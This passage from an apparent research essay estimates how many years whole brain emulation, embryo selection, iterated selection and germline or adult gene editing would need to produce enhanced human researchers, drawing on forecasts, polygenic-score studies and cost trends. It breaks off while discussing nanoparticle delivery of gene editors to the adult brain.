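Yudkowsky has endorsed at least a limited version of each objection. His 2006 argument that AI would come before upgraded uploads resembles the spillover objection, but it was about which technology would come first, and he did not conclude that brain research was harmful. In the same draft, he expressed doubts about small gains, warned about sanity, and feared that a malicious augmented human would build an AI. That fear is narrower than Benson-Tilsen's worry, which includes well-meaning people who take jobs in AI.

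Benson-Tilsen has stated the spillover and value objections to emulation more directly, but he published them as an advocate of germline engineering, so they can't be taken as MIRI's position. Soares and Yudkowsky both accept that enhanced people might seize power, but they still recommend enhancement.

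## Years needed for whole brain emulation

Nearly all of the lead time for emulating a working researcher is $r$, the years of research before the technique works. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which drew on a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, describes the research needed to scan a brain, model it and run the model.

A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, while an emulation has to reproduce the internal processes that cause them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If a user asks the model about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the diarist would remember the event or say that it couldn't remember it.

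### From a dead brain to a running model

Scanning at this level of detail destroys the brain. Researchers fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres can be 50 nanometres across or less, and the workshop's consensus was that a scanner would need a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.

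A human brain has a volume of roughly 1.4 million cubic millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging all of it at 10 nanometres in every direction would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of data (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). A mouse brain would produce about a thousandth of a zettabyte. Compression can already shrink such data by up to 128 times, so microscope speed is probably the greater obstacle. Expansion microscopy may help, because it swells the tissue with a polymer until ordinary light microscopes can trace the neurons. It also lets researchers stain particular proteins, which electron microscopes barely show.

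To turn the images into a model, software first traces each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes splits one neuron or merges two, and people have to find and correct these errors. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, writes in his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that correcting a fruit fly neuron typically takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches, can take 40 hours or more. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, reduces this labour about 80-fold.

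The result is a connectome, or wiring diagram, which leaves out how strongly and how quickly each neuron responds. Researchers would ideally set those values in a model by recording every neuron in a living brain, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The record for the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, is around half. When the worm can crawl freely, the figure drops below a third, partly because its head swings nearly twice its own width every second. In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons, a little over 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. The lack of these recordings is the main bottleneck in building a model, and automatic tracing doesn't remove it.

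The computing power needed to run the model depends on how detailed it is. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail. At level 4, each neuron is a simple unit that fires or stays silent. Level 5 adds the currents and ion channels in the neuron's membrane, level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules, and level 7 adds the concentrations of proteins. Level 11 includes quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between levels 4 and 6.

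Schons estimates that a model the size of a human brain would need about 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs), even with the simplest kind of simulated neuron. The GPUs would spend most of their time moving data instead of calculating, so memory and the links between chips are now tighter limits than processing speed. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs. It simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of normal speed. The team had guessed the connections from an MRI scan and given each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

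Speed affects $w$, the number of years the emulations must work. At 1/120th of normal speed, an emulated researcher would need 120 years to do one year's work.

### Sandberg's forecast of 2014

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to put dates on the roadmap. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain input at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how often each result occurs. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios from these inputs:

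- The level of detail centres on level 5 and varies by about a level. It determines how much computing power an emulation needs.
- The budget for computing lies between $1 million and $1 billion.
- The price of computing follows a curve fitted to historical data. Each scenario uses a different random sample of the data, and the curve eventually flattens.
- Serious work on brain-scale scanning starts at some point in the next 30 years. It takes about 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10.
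- Learning to interpret the scans starts at the same time but has a standard deviation of 30 years. Sandberg considered this the hardest part to estimate.

An emulation arrives when the slowest of the three technologies is ready:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{neuroscience}})$$

In the successful scenarios, the median completion date for whole brain emulation is 2064. A quarter of these scenarios finish before 2053 and three quarters before 2080, but only 2.4% finish before 2040. Hardware is the last requirement to be met in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

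These dates apply only if emulation arrives at all. In 20% of the scenarios, computers never become good enough, so the overall chance of an emulation before 2064 is about 40%. That estimate also assumes that someone can work out how to interpret the scans. Sandberg wrote that readers should take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", because the model largely combines his own guesses.

In *Computing cost floor soon*, the economist Robin Hanson responded to an earlier version of the model, which had a median of 2059. He objected that its flattening price curve makes the cost of computing soon reach a floor and never fall further. When Sandberg instead fitted a simple exponential curve, which has no floor, the median moved about half a century later, to 2115, because that curve follows the slower long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000.

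In the model, the first emulation may arrive before emulation is useful. When hardware is the last technology to arrive, a million dollars buys at most one emulation running at normal speed, and in the worst case a single emulation costs the whole billion-dollar budget. One emulated researcher of ordinary ability would hardly help with alignment, so the lead time would continue until prices fell enough for people to run many copies, or fast ones. If neuroscience is the last to arrive, computers may already be cheap enough to run large numbers of copies from the start.

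This was probably the best forecast MIRI had between 2020 and 2022. MIRI knew about it, since Sandberg thanked the institute for discussions that helped shape his assumptions. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of a series based on MIRI's reading guide, also mentioned the model and gave Bostrom's own estimate that the technologies looked attainable "very roughly mid-century". In August 2022, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's paper *Everything and More*, then in proof at the *Journal of Philosophy*, still used 2064 as the date to argue against, which suggests no newer forecast had replaced it. Counting from 2021, the model's median of 2064 meant a lead time of 43 years.

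A second assessment from 2014, *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, examined whether emulation was plausible by 2063. It named the development of tiny probes to collect data from living brains as one of the two most uncertain factors. That judgment has held up well, because computers have improved enormously since then, while recordings of living brains are still far from complete.

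### Worms, flies and mice

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. Researchers have mapped about ten worms, the brain of an adult female fruit fly, and the brain and nerve cord of a male. They have also imaged several whole larval zebrafish brains and are still correcting the tracing. In mammals, the largest dense reconstruction covers a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. A similar volume of human cortex contains about 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully corrected the tracing of 104 of them.

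Models of these animals reproduce parts of their behaviour. In 2024, a group at the University of California, Berkeley built a model from the wiring of all 140,000 neurons in the fly's brain. When they sent simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons, the resulting patterns of activity roughly matched recordings from real flies. The model could reproduce feeding and grooming responses, but the group had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering. The model could not fly, learn or court a mate. In 2026, *The Verge* covered a more ambitious claim under the headline "No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer".

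Critics often point out that the worm's wiring diagram dates from 1986, yet there is still no convincing digital copy of the worm. A guide on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 addresses this objection and the disappointing record of the Blue Brain Project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain. The European Union later adopted related goals in a ten-year programme costing roughly €1 billion. The programme produced useful tools, but several of the original goals proved harder than expected. The guide replies that in 2005 nobody had even one computer model of a worm, whereas researchers now have whole insect connectomes and several prototype models. This is real progress, but an expensive project with a ten-year deadline has already fallen short once, which is a reason to distrust dates that depend mainly on funding.

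In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and correcting errors another $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks the same map could be made in about five years for $100 million, though later in his essay he puts the cost of a first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions. His plan relies on PATHFINDER, expansion microscopy, and protein "barcodes" from the nonprofit E11 Bio that give each neuron its own colour. Nobody has yet combined these techniques on a whole mouse brain. The US National Institutes of Health are more cautious, aiming to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a full map by 2033.

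### Scaling the fly connectome to a human brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fly's. At 25 minutes per neuron, proofreading the fly brain takes about 29 person-years, if a person works 2,000 hours a year. If a human neuron takes 40 hours, as a mouse neuron does, the human brain takes 1.7 billion person-years. If PATHFINDER's 80-fold saving carries over, this falls to about 21 million. A team of 10,000 people working for ten years could spend only eight seconds on each neuron, so proofreading a human brain needs almost complete automation.

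Imaging is less hopeless. At 10 nanometres in every direction, the human brain contains about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) gives rough figures for different microscopes. The fastest, a light microscope for expanded tissue, images about $10^{13}$ voxels an hour at a cost of $125. A thousand of them would take about 16 years to image one brain, at a cost of about $18 billion. The fastest electron microscope is nearly as quick but costs about three times as much per voxel, while Zeiss's multi-beam machines are about a hundred times slower. These figures are accurate only to within a factor of ten or so, and they assume that the fast microscopes could work at 10-nanometre resolution.

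Cost per neuron gives another way to estimate the date. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100. That is a 165-fold fall over the 38 years from 1986 to 2024, or a halving every 5.2 years. If the trend continues, the years needed to go from a cost of $c_0$ to a cost of $c_1$ are

$$n = 5.2 \times \log_2 \frac{c_0}{c_1}$$

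Schons calculates that mapping a human connectome for about $1 billion requires lowering the cost to $0.01 per neuron. Starting from $100, the trend reaches that in 69 years, around 2093. A budget of $100 billion raises the target to about $1.16 per neuron, which the trend reaches in 33 years, around 2057. Both dates are optimistic in that $100 is the price for small animals. For rodents, Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron, and starting from that figure adds 17 years to either date.

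The projected dates are also pessimistic because a single tool that cuts the cost 80-fold matches about 33 years of the old trend. PATHFINDER may be such a tool for the proofreading part of the cost. The spread of dates therefore depends mostly on whether a few more reductions of that size occur. Even then, the work would produce only a wiring diagram.

### Does the wiring suffice?

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap assumes that the brain has a scale below which the details stop mattering, so engineers can copy it at that scale and ignore the rest. They call this scale separation. A programmer can emulate an old computer without modelling the electric currents in its chips, because the machine's logic doesn't depend on the details of the currents. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation, since small swirls affect large ones. If the brain lacks it too, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

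*Everything and More* argues that an emulation must at least capture detail finer than the brain's wiring. Chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine can switch a whole circuit on or off and change how a neuron fires, yet they do not appear in a connectome. In the worm, they act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can put people to sleep or make them hallucinate, probably without changing the connectome. Mandelbaum concludes that someone who wants to emulate a mind must either accept that its important properties lie below the level of neurons, perhaps far below, and collect much more data, or accept that consciousness depends on biological tissue, in which case software could not reproduce it.

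The first option is less damaging than Mandelbaum suggests, because few serious proposals rely on wiring alone. The workshop's range of levels 4 to 6 included ion channels and neurotransmitter concentrations. The argument becomes serious if an emulation needs much more detail than that. Sandberg's model suggests that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it requires more than about $10^{27}$ million instructions per second, which is roughly enough to simulate the brain's proteins at level 7. Two workshop participants thought elements of levels 8 or 9, which are beyond that limit, might be necessary at first. Richard Jones believes an emulation must simulate molecules, which would also exceed the limit.

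Mandelbaum raises the second option because it could affect motivation. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. If a copied mind felt nothing, it might want nothing, and a billion copies with no wish to work on a problem would not solve it. This is a good objection to copying the brain's wiring without the chemistry of reward and mood. It is much weaker against an emulation that reproduces every process that causes behaviour, since that emulation would work whenever the original would, whether or not it felt anything. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out the biological theory of consciousness.

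Kording and colleagues, a group of neuroscientists, two of whom co-wrote the 2025 report, agree that wiring is not enough. They propose to train a "compiler", software that would predict how a synapse behaves from images of it, stained to show its molecules. The training data, which do not yet exist, would come from imaging and stimulating the same pieces of tissue, covering hundreds of kinds of synapse under different conditions. Once the compiler worked, researchers could apply it to a dead brain whose activity had never been recorded. Kording and colleagues suggest testing the idea first on the retina, and accept that if it fails there, the programme fails. A working compiler could also contribute to neuromorphic spillover.

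Whole brain emulation might go wrong in several ways. A synapse's strength depends on its recent activity and on chemical changes that current stains may miss, and some of that information may be lost after death. Small errors in billions of synapses might cancel out, as they tend to in artificial networks, or they might add up.

The lead time depends mainly on whether a dead brain still contains the missing information. If it does, collecting the training data is a large but ordinary research programme that could go on while microscopes improve. If it doesn't, researchers would need recordings from living human brains at a scale no known method can reach. Zanichelli and colleagues say the question of which biological details matter is central and unresolved, and they propose to answer it in worms, flies and fish before anyone pays for work on a mammal.

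### Low, middle and high estimates

| Estimate | Date of first human emulation | Years from 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Late 2040s | About 22 | Schons's optimistic date |
| Middle | 2064 | 38 | Sandberg's median |
| High | Late 2090s | About 72 | Schons's date plus his largest margin of error |

For his optimistic date, Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation would follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one for tens of billions. He adds that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years and that costs could be ten times higher. His budget of tens of billions depends on further savings, since his simple extrapolation from the mouse puts the first human connectome alone at about $100 billion. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also says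 that a human emulation is probably a few decades away, but this is not independent support because one of the institute's scientists helped write the 2025 report.

AI might speed up the work, but Schons doubts it will change his dates much, because many steps involve handling real tissue and have to happen in sequence. An AI able to remove those delays would probably be close to AGI, which would leave little time to use the emulations.

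Even if the low date is right, the first emulation may not be the kind that a human-first route needs. Schons expects early emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would be generic humans without any particular person's memories or skills. Sandberg and Bostrom also considered a generic human emulation easier to achieve than a copy of an individual. A generic emulation would have to learn mathematics and alignment research from the beginning, which adds back the training time $t$ and perhaps some of the time spent growing up. Fast hardware could shorten both in calendar years.

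The middle estimate is twelve years old, and some evidence since then favors an earlier date while some favors a later one. Computing power no longer looks like the most likely obstacle for simple neuron models, but interpreting the scans, which Sandberg found hardest to predict, has become the main one. Adding the smaller of Schons's two margins to his optimistic date gives the late 2060s, close to Sandberg's median, although they reasoned differently.

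Whole brain emulation could take longer than the high estimate. Sandberg's exponential version has a median of 2115, 89 years away. If the brain has no scale at which the details stop mattering, no lead time would be long enough.

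## Years needed for embryo selection and germline editing

Embryo selection is already available commercially, while whole brain emulation has a long lead time because nobody knows how to do it yet. A couple could use embryo selection this year, but their child would not be a working researcher until the late 2040s and would probably gain only a few IQ points from it. Stronger methods might add far more, but they need years of research first, and the children would take just as long to grow up.

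### How a polygenic score works

To build a polygenic score, researchers start with a genome-wide association study, which compares the DNA of many thousands of people with their results on some test. For each common genetic variant, the study estimates how much a person's result rises or falls with each copy. Nearly all of these effects are tiny. To score a new genome, software multiplies the number of copies of each variant by its estimated effect and adds up the results. Laboratories can score an embryo because they can now read enough of its DNA from a single cell.

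Geneticists measure the accuracy of a score by $r^2$, the share of the variation in a trait that it predicts. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, give an approximate rule for how accuracy grows with the size of the study:

$$r^2 = \frac{h^2}{1 + \dfrac{M}{N h^2}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people in the study, $M$ is the effective number of genetic markers, and $h^2$ is the share of variation that the measured variants could predict if researchers knew every effect exactly. As $N$ grows, $r^2$ rises toward $h^2$. In 2019, studies of about 300,000 people produced scores that predicted roughly 5% of the variation in intelligence.

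Parents choosing among their own embryos can select from only part of the population's variation in a genetic score, because the embryos differ only in which half of each parent's genes they inherited. In a simple model, the score's variance among siblings is half its variance in the population.

A score for intelligence also loses accuracy within a family. Among strangers, it predicts test results partly because certain genes are correlated with ancestry, wealth and upbringing, which siblings share. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, measured the loss in non-identical twins born in England and Wales between 1994 and 1996. In early adulthood, the correlation between the score and general cognitive ability was 0.30 among unrelated people but only 0.15 within twin pairs. The loss was much smaller for adult height, where 87% of the correlation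 remained within pairs.

### The gain from choosing among embryos

Let $m_n$ be the expected value of the largest of $n$ random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so the average gain from implanting the highest-scoring of $n$ embryos instead of a random one is

$$G_n = m_n \times 15 \times \sqrt{\frac{r^2}{2}}$$

The 2 under the root accounts for the halved variance among siblings. With ten embryos, $m_{10}$ is about 1.54. If the score predicts 10% of the variation, the gain is $1.54 \times 15 \times \sqrt{0.05}$, or about 5 points.

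That calculation overstates the gain if the 10% comes from a study of unrelated people. The correlation within families should replace $r$. With the twin study's figure of 0.15, the gain from ten embryos falls to about 2.4 points. That correlation has a standard error of 0.04, so the true gain from that score could plausibly be between about 1 and 4 points.

Going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles $m_n$. Improving the score helps more, but common variants can predict only so much. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay by a writer on statistical genetics, assumes that such a score could predict at most 14% of the variation within families, which gives about 6 points from ten embryos. The essay adds that one person's IQ result typically differs by 8 points between two tests a month apart. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*,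 an older analysis, put the upper bound at 9 points because it assumed that common variants could explain 33% of the variation.

### The studies of 2014 and 2019

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by about 11.5 points. Their simulation assumed that the genetic part of IQ has a standard deviation of 7.5 points among siblings and that parents could measure it perfectly. In the gain formula, this amounts to an $r^2$ of 50%. Even on that assumption, they expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects on society over the next 50 years.

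Karavani and colleagues tested how much selecting embryos with a real polygenic score could raise IQ. They randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men as if they were couples, and simulated the children of 500 pairs. Their score predicted 4.3% of the variation in IQ. The best of ten simulated embryos gained about 3 points on average, and the best of five about 2.5. Five is the more realistic number, since a typical IVF cycle yields three to eight viable embryos.

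The difference between 11.5 points and 3 comes almost entirely from the score. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that geneticists had found every relevant gene, whereas Karavani and colleagues used the score available in 2019. The later estimate has risen since, as they predicted. They thought a study of ten million people could raise the gain from ten embryos to about 7 points. However, they assumed that the score would work as well within families as between them, so their figures may be too high.

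Individual results would vary widely around the average. Karavani and colleagues considered a hypothetical case in which average parents had ten embryos and the score used to choose among them predicted 15% of the variation in IQ. The chosen child would have an expected IQ of about 106, but the 95% range would run from 88 to 125, and the child would have about a one in four chance of falling below the population average.

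They also checked the method against 28 real families with almost ten adult children each. They treated the siblings as embryos and picked the one with the highest score for height. That sibling was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five. The height score was several times more accurate than the IQ score, so selection for IQ would presumably have gone wrong more often.

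Other factors would also reduce the gain from selection. About 35% of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the mother is 35, and 60% when she is 40. Some healthy embryos never lead to a birth. Selecting for several unrelated traits also reduces the gain in each one, by half if there are four traits of equal weight.

### Scores that companies sell

*How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by the co-founder of a gene-editing company, reports that the start-up Heliospect has quietly offered parents IQ predictions for their embryos and that selection could add about 3 to 7 points. It estimates a gain of about 2 points from choosing the best of two embryos, about 6 from the best of ten, and about 12 from the best of 500. Its figure for ten embryos matches the critical essay's ceiling, so both sides roughly agree on the most that selection can do, but they disagree about whether anyone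 has a genetic score accurate enough to achieve it.

The developers of one commercial score claim to have come close. They tested it on 4,642 sibling pairs from UK Biobank, a large British medical database, whom they had excluded from the data used to build it. The score's correlation with a short reasoning test was 0.41 across the population and 0.36 within families. After adding a sample of American children and correcting for the imprecision of the test, which has only 13 questions, the developers estimated the within-family correlation with underlying ability at 0.45. At that correlation, selecting among ten embryos would gain about 7 IQ points.

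The uncorrected correlation of 0.36 means the score predicts about 13% of the variation, just under the 14% ceiling. If the ceiling also comes from imprecise tests, correcting for that imprecision would raise the ceiling too. The developers' result is therefore possible, but outsiders can't check it fully because the company kept its scoring method secret. One of the journal's three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless it disclosed the details. The developers also built a comparison score from public data, and report that most of its accuracy remained within families too. That is hard to reconcile with the twin study, in which about half the accuracy was lost.

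| Score | Correlation within families | Gain from 5 embryos | Gain from 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues' twin study | 0.15 | 1.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Example with $r^2$ = 10% | 0.32 | 3.9 points | 5.2 points |
| Critical essay's ceiling of 14% | 0.37 | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |
| Commercial score, after correction | 0.45 | 5.5 points | 7.3 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 0.71 | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

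All of these gains are calculated from the formula, and nobody has measured them in children whose parents selected them for IQ. The 2025 review *Foretelling the Future* still calls polygenic embryo screening experimental and notes that most of the data come from models rather than clinical outcomes. The 2026 review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* says that fertility clinics do not offer it as standard care and that professional societies have warned that it is not ready.

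Even 11.5 points is less than one standard deviation. To reach Benson-Tilsen's target of seven, a child with that gain would have to start more than six standard deviations above the mean, and almost nobody does. One round of selection therefore produces too small a gain, however late AGI arrives.

### Repeated selection

Breeders get large changes by selecting in every generation. Iterated embryo selection would do the same without waiting for each generation to grow up. A laboratory would choose the best embryos from several couples, take stem cells from them, and turn those cells into eggs and sperm. It would combine these to make a new set of embryos, choose the best, and repeat the process. A woman would carry to term only an embryo from the last set. Shulman and Bostrom thought this could compress many generations of selection into a few years or less.

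MIRI once took the idea seriously, and announced their study in *New Paper* (2013). Shulman had co-written the study while he was a MIRI research fellow. MIRI wrote that repeated selection might be the only form of intelligence amplification, apart from brain emulation, strong enough to change the odds of getting aligned AI first if AGI arrived this century. But it was unsure whether the change would be for the better. A smarter humanity might be wiser, or it might speed up AGI more than alignment, because many people can work on AGI in parallel. MIRI's stated reservation about the strongest genetic method was about safety, and it did not say that the method would come too late.

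If every round gave the same gain, the total after $k$ rounds would be

$$k \times G_n$$

A laboratory could produce some people seven standard deviations above the current average by raising the average by five, or 75 points. If the children varied as much as people do now, about one in 44 would reach that level. With ten embryos per round, a gain of 75 points would take about seven rounds on Shulman and Bostrom's assumption, about ten with the commercial score, and about 31 with the score from the twin study.

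These totals are too optimistic because later rounds would probably gain less. Each round uses up some of the variation that the score can detect. Many variants in a score are only markers that people tend to inherit together with the variant that matters, and every new round of eggs and sperm can separate the two. Any error in the score would also build up. If a variant were in the score only because it is more common in wealthy families, and had no effect on the brain, the laboratory would still select for it in all ten rounds.

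The missing technology is a way to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* calls this the main technical obstacle. Karavani and colleagues thought in 2019 that the technology was not close to use in human reproduction. The median forecaster on Metaculus once expected the first birth from such cells by 2033. But that forecast is for a single birth, and repeated selection would need cells that stay healthy through many rounds.

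### Editing many sites

Editing could change an embryo's variants directly, without relying on a lucky combination. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited children, whose embryos he had injected with the editing tool CRISPR. According to *How to Make Superbabies*, all three children were healthy six years later.

Editing an embryo directly allows only a few changes. The gene editors should ideally finish before the embryo's first cell division, because otherwise only some cells will carry an edit. Too many editors at once can kill the cell. *How to Make Superbabies* puts the limit at perhaps five edits. *Embryo editing*, which used data from 2015, found that even the largest known variant added only about half an IQ point. Five edits of that size would add about 2.5 points, roughly the gain from selecting among five embryos in 2019.

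Advocates therefore want to edit stem cells first. A laboratory could make some changes, grow copies of the cell, read their DNA to find errors, discard the bad copies and repeat. It could make hundreds of edits this way before turning a cell into an embryo. But stem cells usually lose the ability to form a whole organism once they grow in a dish. In December 2023, Sergiy Velychko and his collaborators reported that changing one amino acid in one of the proteins used to make stem cells produced more capable stem cells, apparently in every mammal they tried. *How to Make Superbabies* treats this as a breakthrough, but the technique still has to work well enough in primates to produce healthy offspring.

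The essay estimates that 500 edits would raise IQ by about 50 points. This may look impossible if common variants explain only 14% of the differences between siblings, but a simple model shows why it isn't. Suppose that $M$ variants affect IQ, that each copy has the same effect $a$, and that half of all copies are the favourable kind. If the variants together account for a variance of $V$, then

$$a = \sqrt{\frac{2V}{M}}$$

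For 10,000 variants that explain 14% of the variance in IQ, the explained variance $V$ is 31.5 and the effect per copy $a$ is about 0.08 points. Changing 500 copies would add about 40 points. Selection gains little because chance gives every embryo a similar mixture of good and bad variants. An editor could change 500 bad ones, so the limit on gains from selection doesn't apply to editing.

Editing requires better knowledge than selection, however. Selection can rely on a marker that usually accompanies the causal variant, but changing only the marker achieves nothing. If researchers identified the right variant only half the time, the 40 points would become 20. Larger studies can help, and *How to Make Superbabies* claims that collecting more IQ data would more than double the expected gain.

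*Science fictions are outpacing science facts* raises a deeper doubt about the data. Geneticists can separate a variant's effect on the person who carries it from its association with that person's family background. In one analysis of IQ in UK Biobank, the two had a correlation of about −0.59, so variants that seemed helpful by one measure tended to seem harmful by the other. Nobody has a convincing explanation. The essay suggests that the studies contain an unknown source of error, which would also distort the scores, rather than that genes act in opposite directions in parents and children. This is a stronger objection to making 500 edits than to choosing among five embryos, because a family loses little if a predicted gain of 3 points is wrong.

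Side effects are also disputed. Karavani and colleagues warn that genes linked to higher IQ are also linked to autism and anorexia, and that breeding for productivity has harmed the health of cattle and chickens. *How to Make Superbabies* uses chickens as evidence for the other side. Breeders have made them about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, mostly by combining existing variants. They cared little about the birds' health, whereas parents would care a great deal about their children's. The developers of the commercial score found no increase in autistic symptoms among American children with high scores, which is mildly reassuring for small gains.

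The chickens show that selection can move a trait very far, but breeders had many generations to notice mistakes. The essay accepts this point and recommends that the first enhanced children stay roughly within the natural human range. An average child with 50 extra points would have an IQ of 150. To reach seven standard deviations above the mean, a child with the same gain would have to start at 155. So the advocates' cautious version would produce many more brilliant people, but only rarely anyone at the level Benson-Tilsen wants.

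### Permission

Laws differ by method and country. When Karavani and colleagues reviewed them in 2019, the United States did not regulate which traits parents could test embryos for. Much of Europe allowed testing only for a high risk of serious disease, and Britain kept a list of permitted conditions. China and Israel did not allow selection for traits. A ban in one country might only move the work elsewhere, though fewer children would be born from selected or edited embryos if only a few countries allowed the work.

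Public opinion could delay stronger methods even where they are legal. In surveys cited on the EA Forum, 13% to 28% of respondents approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom observed that IVF was about as unpopular before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and that approval then rose sharply. The birth of a healthy child using a stronger method might change minds again, but a child with serious health problems could stop the field for decades.

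Some opponents object to the purpose as well as the risk. One commenter on *New cause area* feared that people would treat unenhanced groups as inferior, as they have treated others they considered genetically inferior. Benson-Tilsen wants the technology to be cheap and open to everyone so that no separate class forms. Wide access would also produce more researchers, but it requires broad public support, which takes time to build.

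### Adding up the years

For a germline method, the lead time $L = r + g + t$ needs an extra year for IVF and pregnancy. Growing up and training take 20 to 25 years in total. For today's embryo selection, the research time $r$ is zero, so a couple who began in late 2026 would have a child ready to do research between about 2047 and 2052. No germline method started then would produce researchers sooner, because even with a perfect editing technique, the children would still have to grow up and train.

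| Estimate | Research | IVF and pregnancy | Growing up and training | Lead time | First researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 years | 1 year | 20 years | 28 years | 2054 |
| Middle | 15 years | 1 year | 23 years | 39 years | 2065 |
| High | 30 years | 1 year | 25 years | 56 years | 2082 |

The research figures are rough judgments. The low figure leaves almost no time for animal trials, because it assumes that repeated selection or large-scale editing is ready by 2033, the date of the old Metaculus forecast for a first birth from lab-grown eggs or sperm. The middle figure allows eight more years to make the methods safe over many rounds of selection or hundreds of edits. The high figure allows for failures in primates, a long ban, or scores that are much worse than their developers believe. If nobody solves these problems, the lead time has no upper limit.

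One advocate who was choosing a career in genetics similarly thought the work would start to produce benefits only if transformative AI did not arrive before 2050. The advocate considered an even chance of a huge impact worth the risk.

Money can shorten only the research, by paying for larger genetic studies, better cognitive tests, more stem-cell laboratories and several lines of animal trials at once. In the middle estimate, halving the research time would bring the first researchers forward by seven or eight years, about a fifth of the total, whereas doing the same for brain emulation would cut its lead time almost in half. The ten years that Benson-Tilsen hopes to save would have to come entirely out of the research time $r$, which is only 15 years in the middle estimate.

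Money cannot shorten pregnancy and can do little to shorten childhood. Good teaching might save a few years of training. Yudkowsky's 2023 objection about the time children need to grow up would therefore apply even if scientists perfected the technique tomorrow.

Caution could add another long delay that money cannot remove. Governments might allow a few hundred enhanced births, then wait to see how the children developed before allowing thousands. Waiting until the first group turned ten would delay the main group of researchers by a decade. The results at that age would still be incomplete, because scores for cognitive ability predict adult ability better than childhood ability. Lin and colleagues found that the correlation between scores and ability among unrelated people rose from 0.20 in childhood to 0.30 in early adulthood.

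## Years needed to enhance living adults

A treatment for adults would avoid the roughly two decades that germline methods need for children to grow up, so almost all of its lead time would be research. Every route that Yudkowsky kept on his 2023 list has this advantage. But nobody has shown that any such treatment would raise an adult's general intelligence, and the main doubt about most candidates is whether they would work.

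### Editing genes in a living brain

In *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023), the pseudonymous LessWrong writers GeneSmith and kman proposed changing hundreds or thousands of genetic variants in an adult's brain cells. GeneSmith had earlier shelved the idea as impractical and returned to it partly because AGI seemed close.

The treatment would start with an injection into a vein of lipid nanoparticles, tiny bubbles of fat like those in some COVID-19 vaccines. Each would carry guide RNA, which matches the stretch of DNA to change, and messenger RNA with the instructions for making a gene editor. Once a particle entered a brain cell, the cell would build the editor, and the guide would lead it to its target. The original CRISPR tool cuts both strands of the DNA, which can destroy a chromosome. GeneSmith and kman would use newer editors that avoid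 this. Base editors change single letters, and prime editors can rewrite up to about a hundred letters.

Most of the brain's roughly 200 billion cells would need the edits. The liver traps most injected nanoparticles, and the blood-brain barrier keeps out most of the rest. Researchers have got nanoparticles across the barrier by attaching a peptide that binds to a receptor for cholesterol particles. But they were delivering chemotherapy to glial cells, the brain's support cells, and reaching neurons may require a different molecule. Viruses enter cells more easily, but they provoke an immune response that makes repeat doses difficult.

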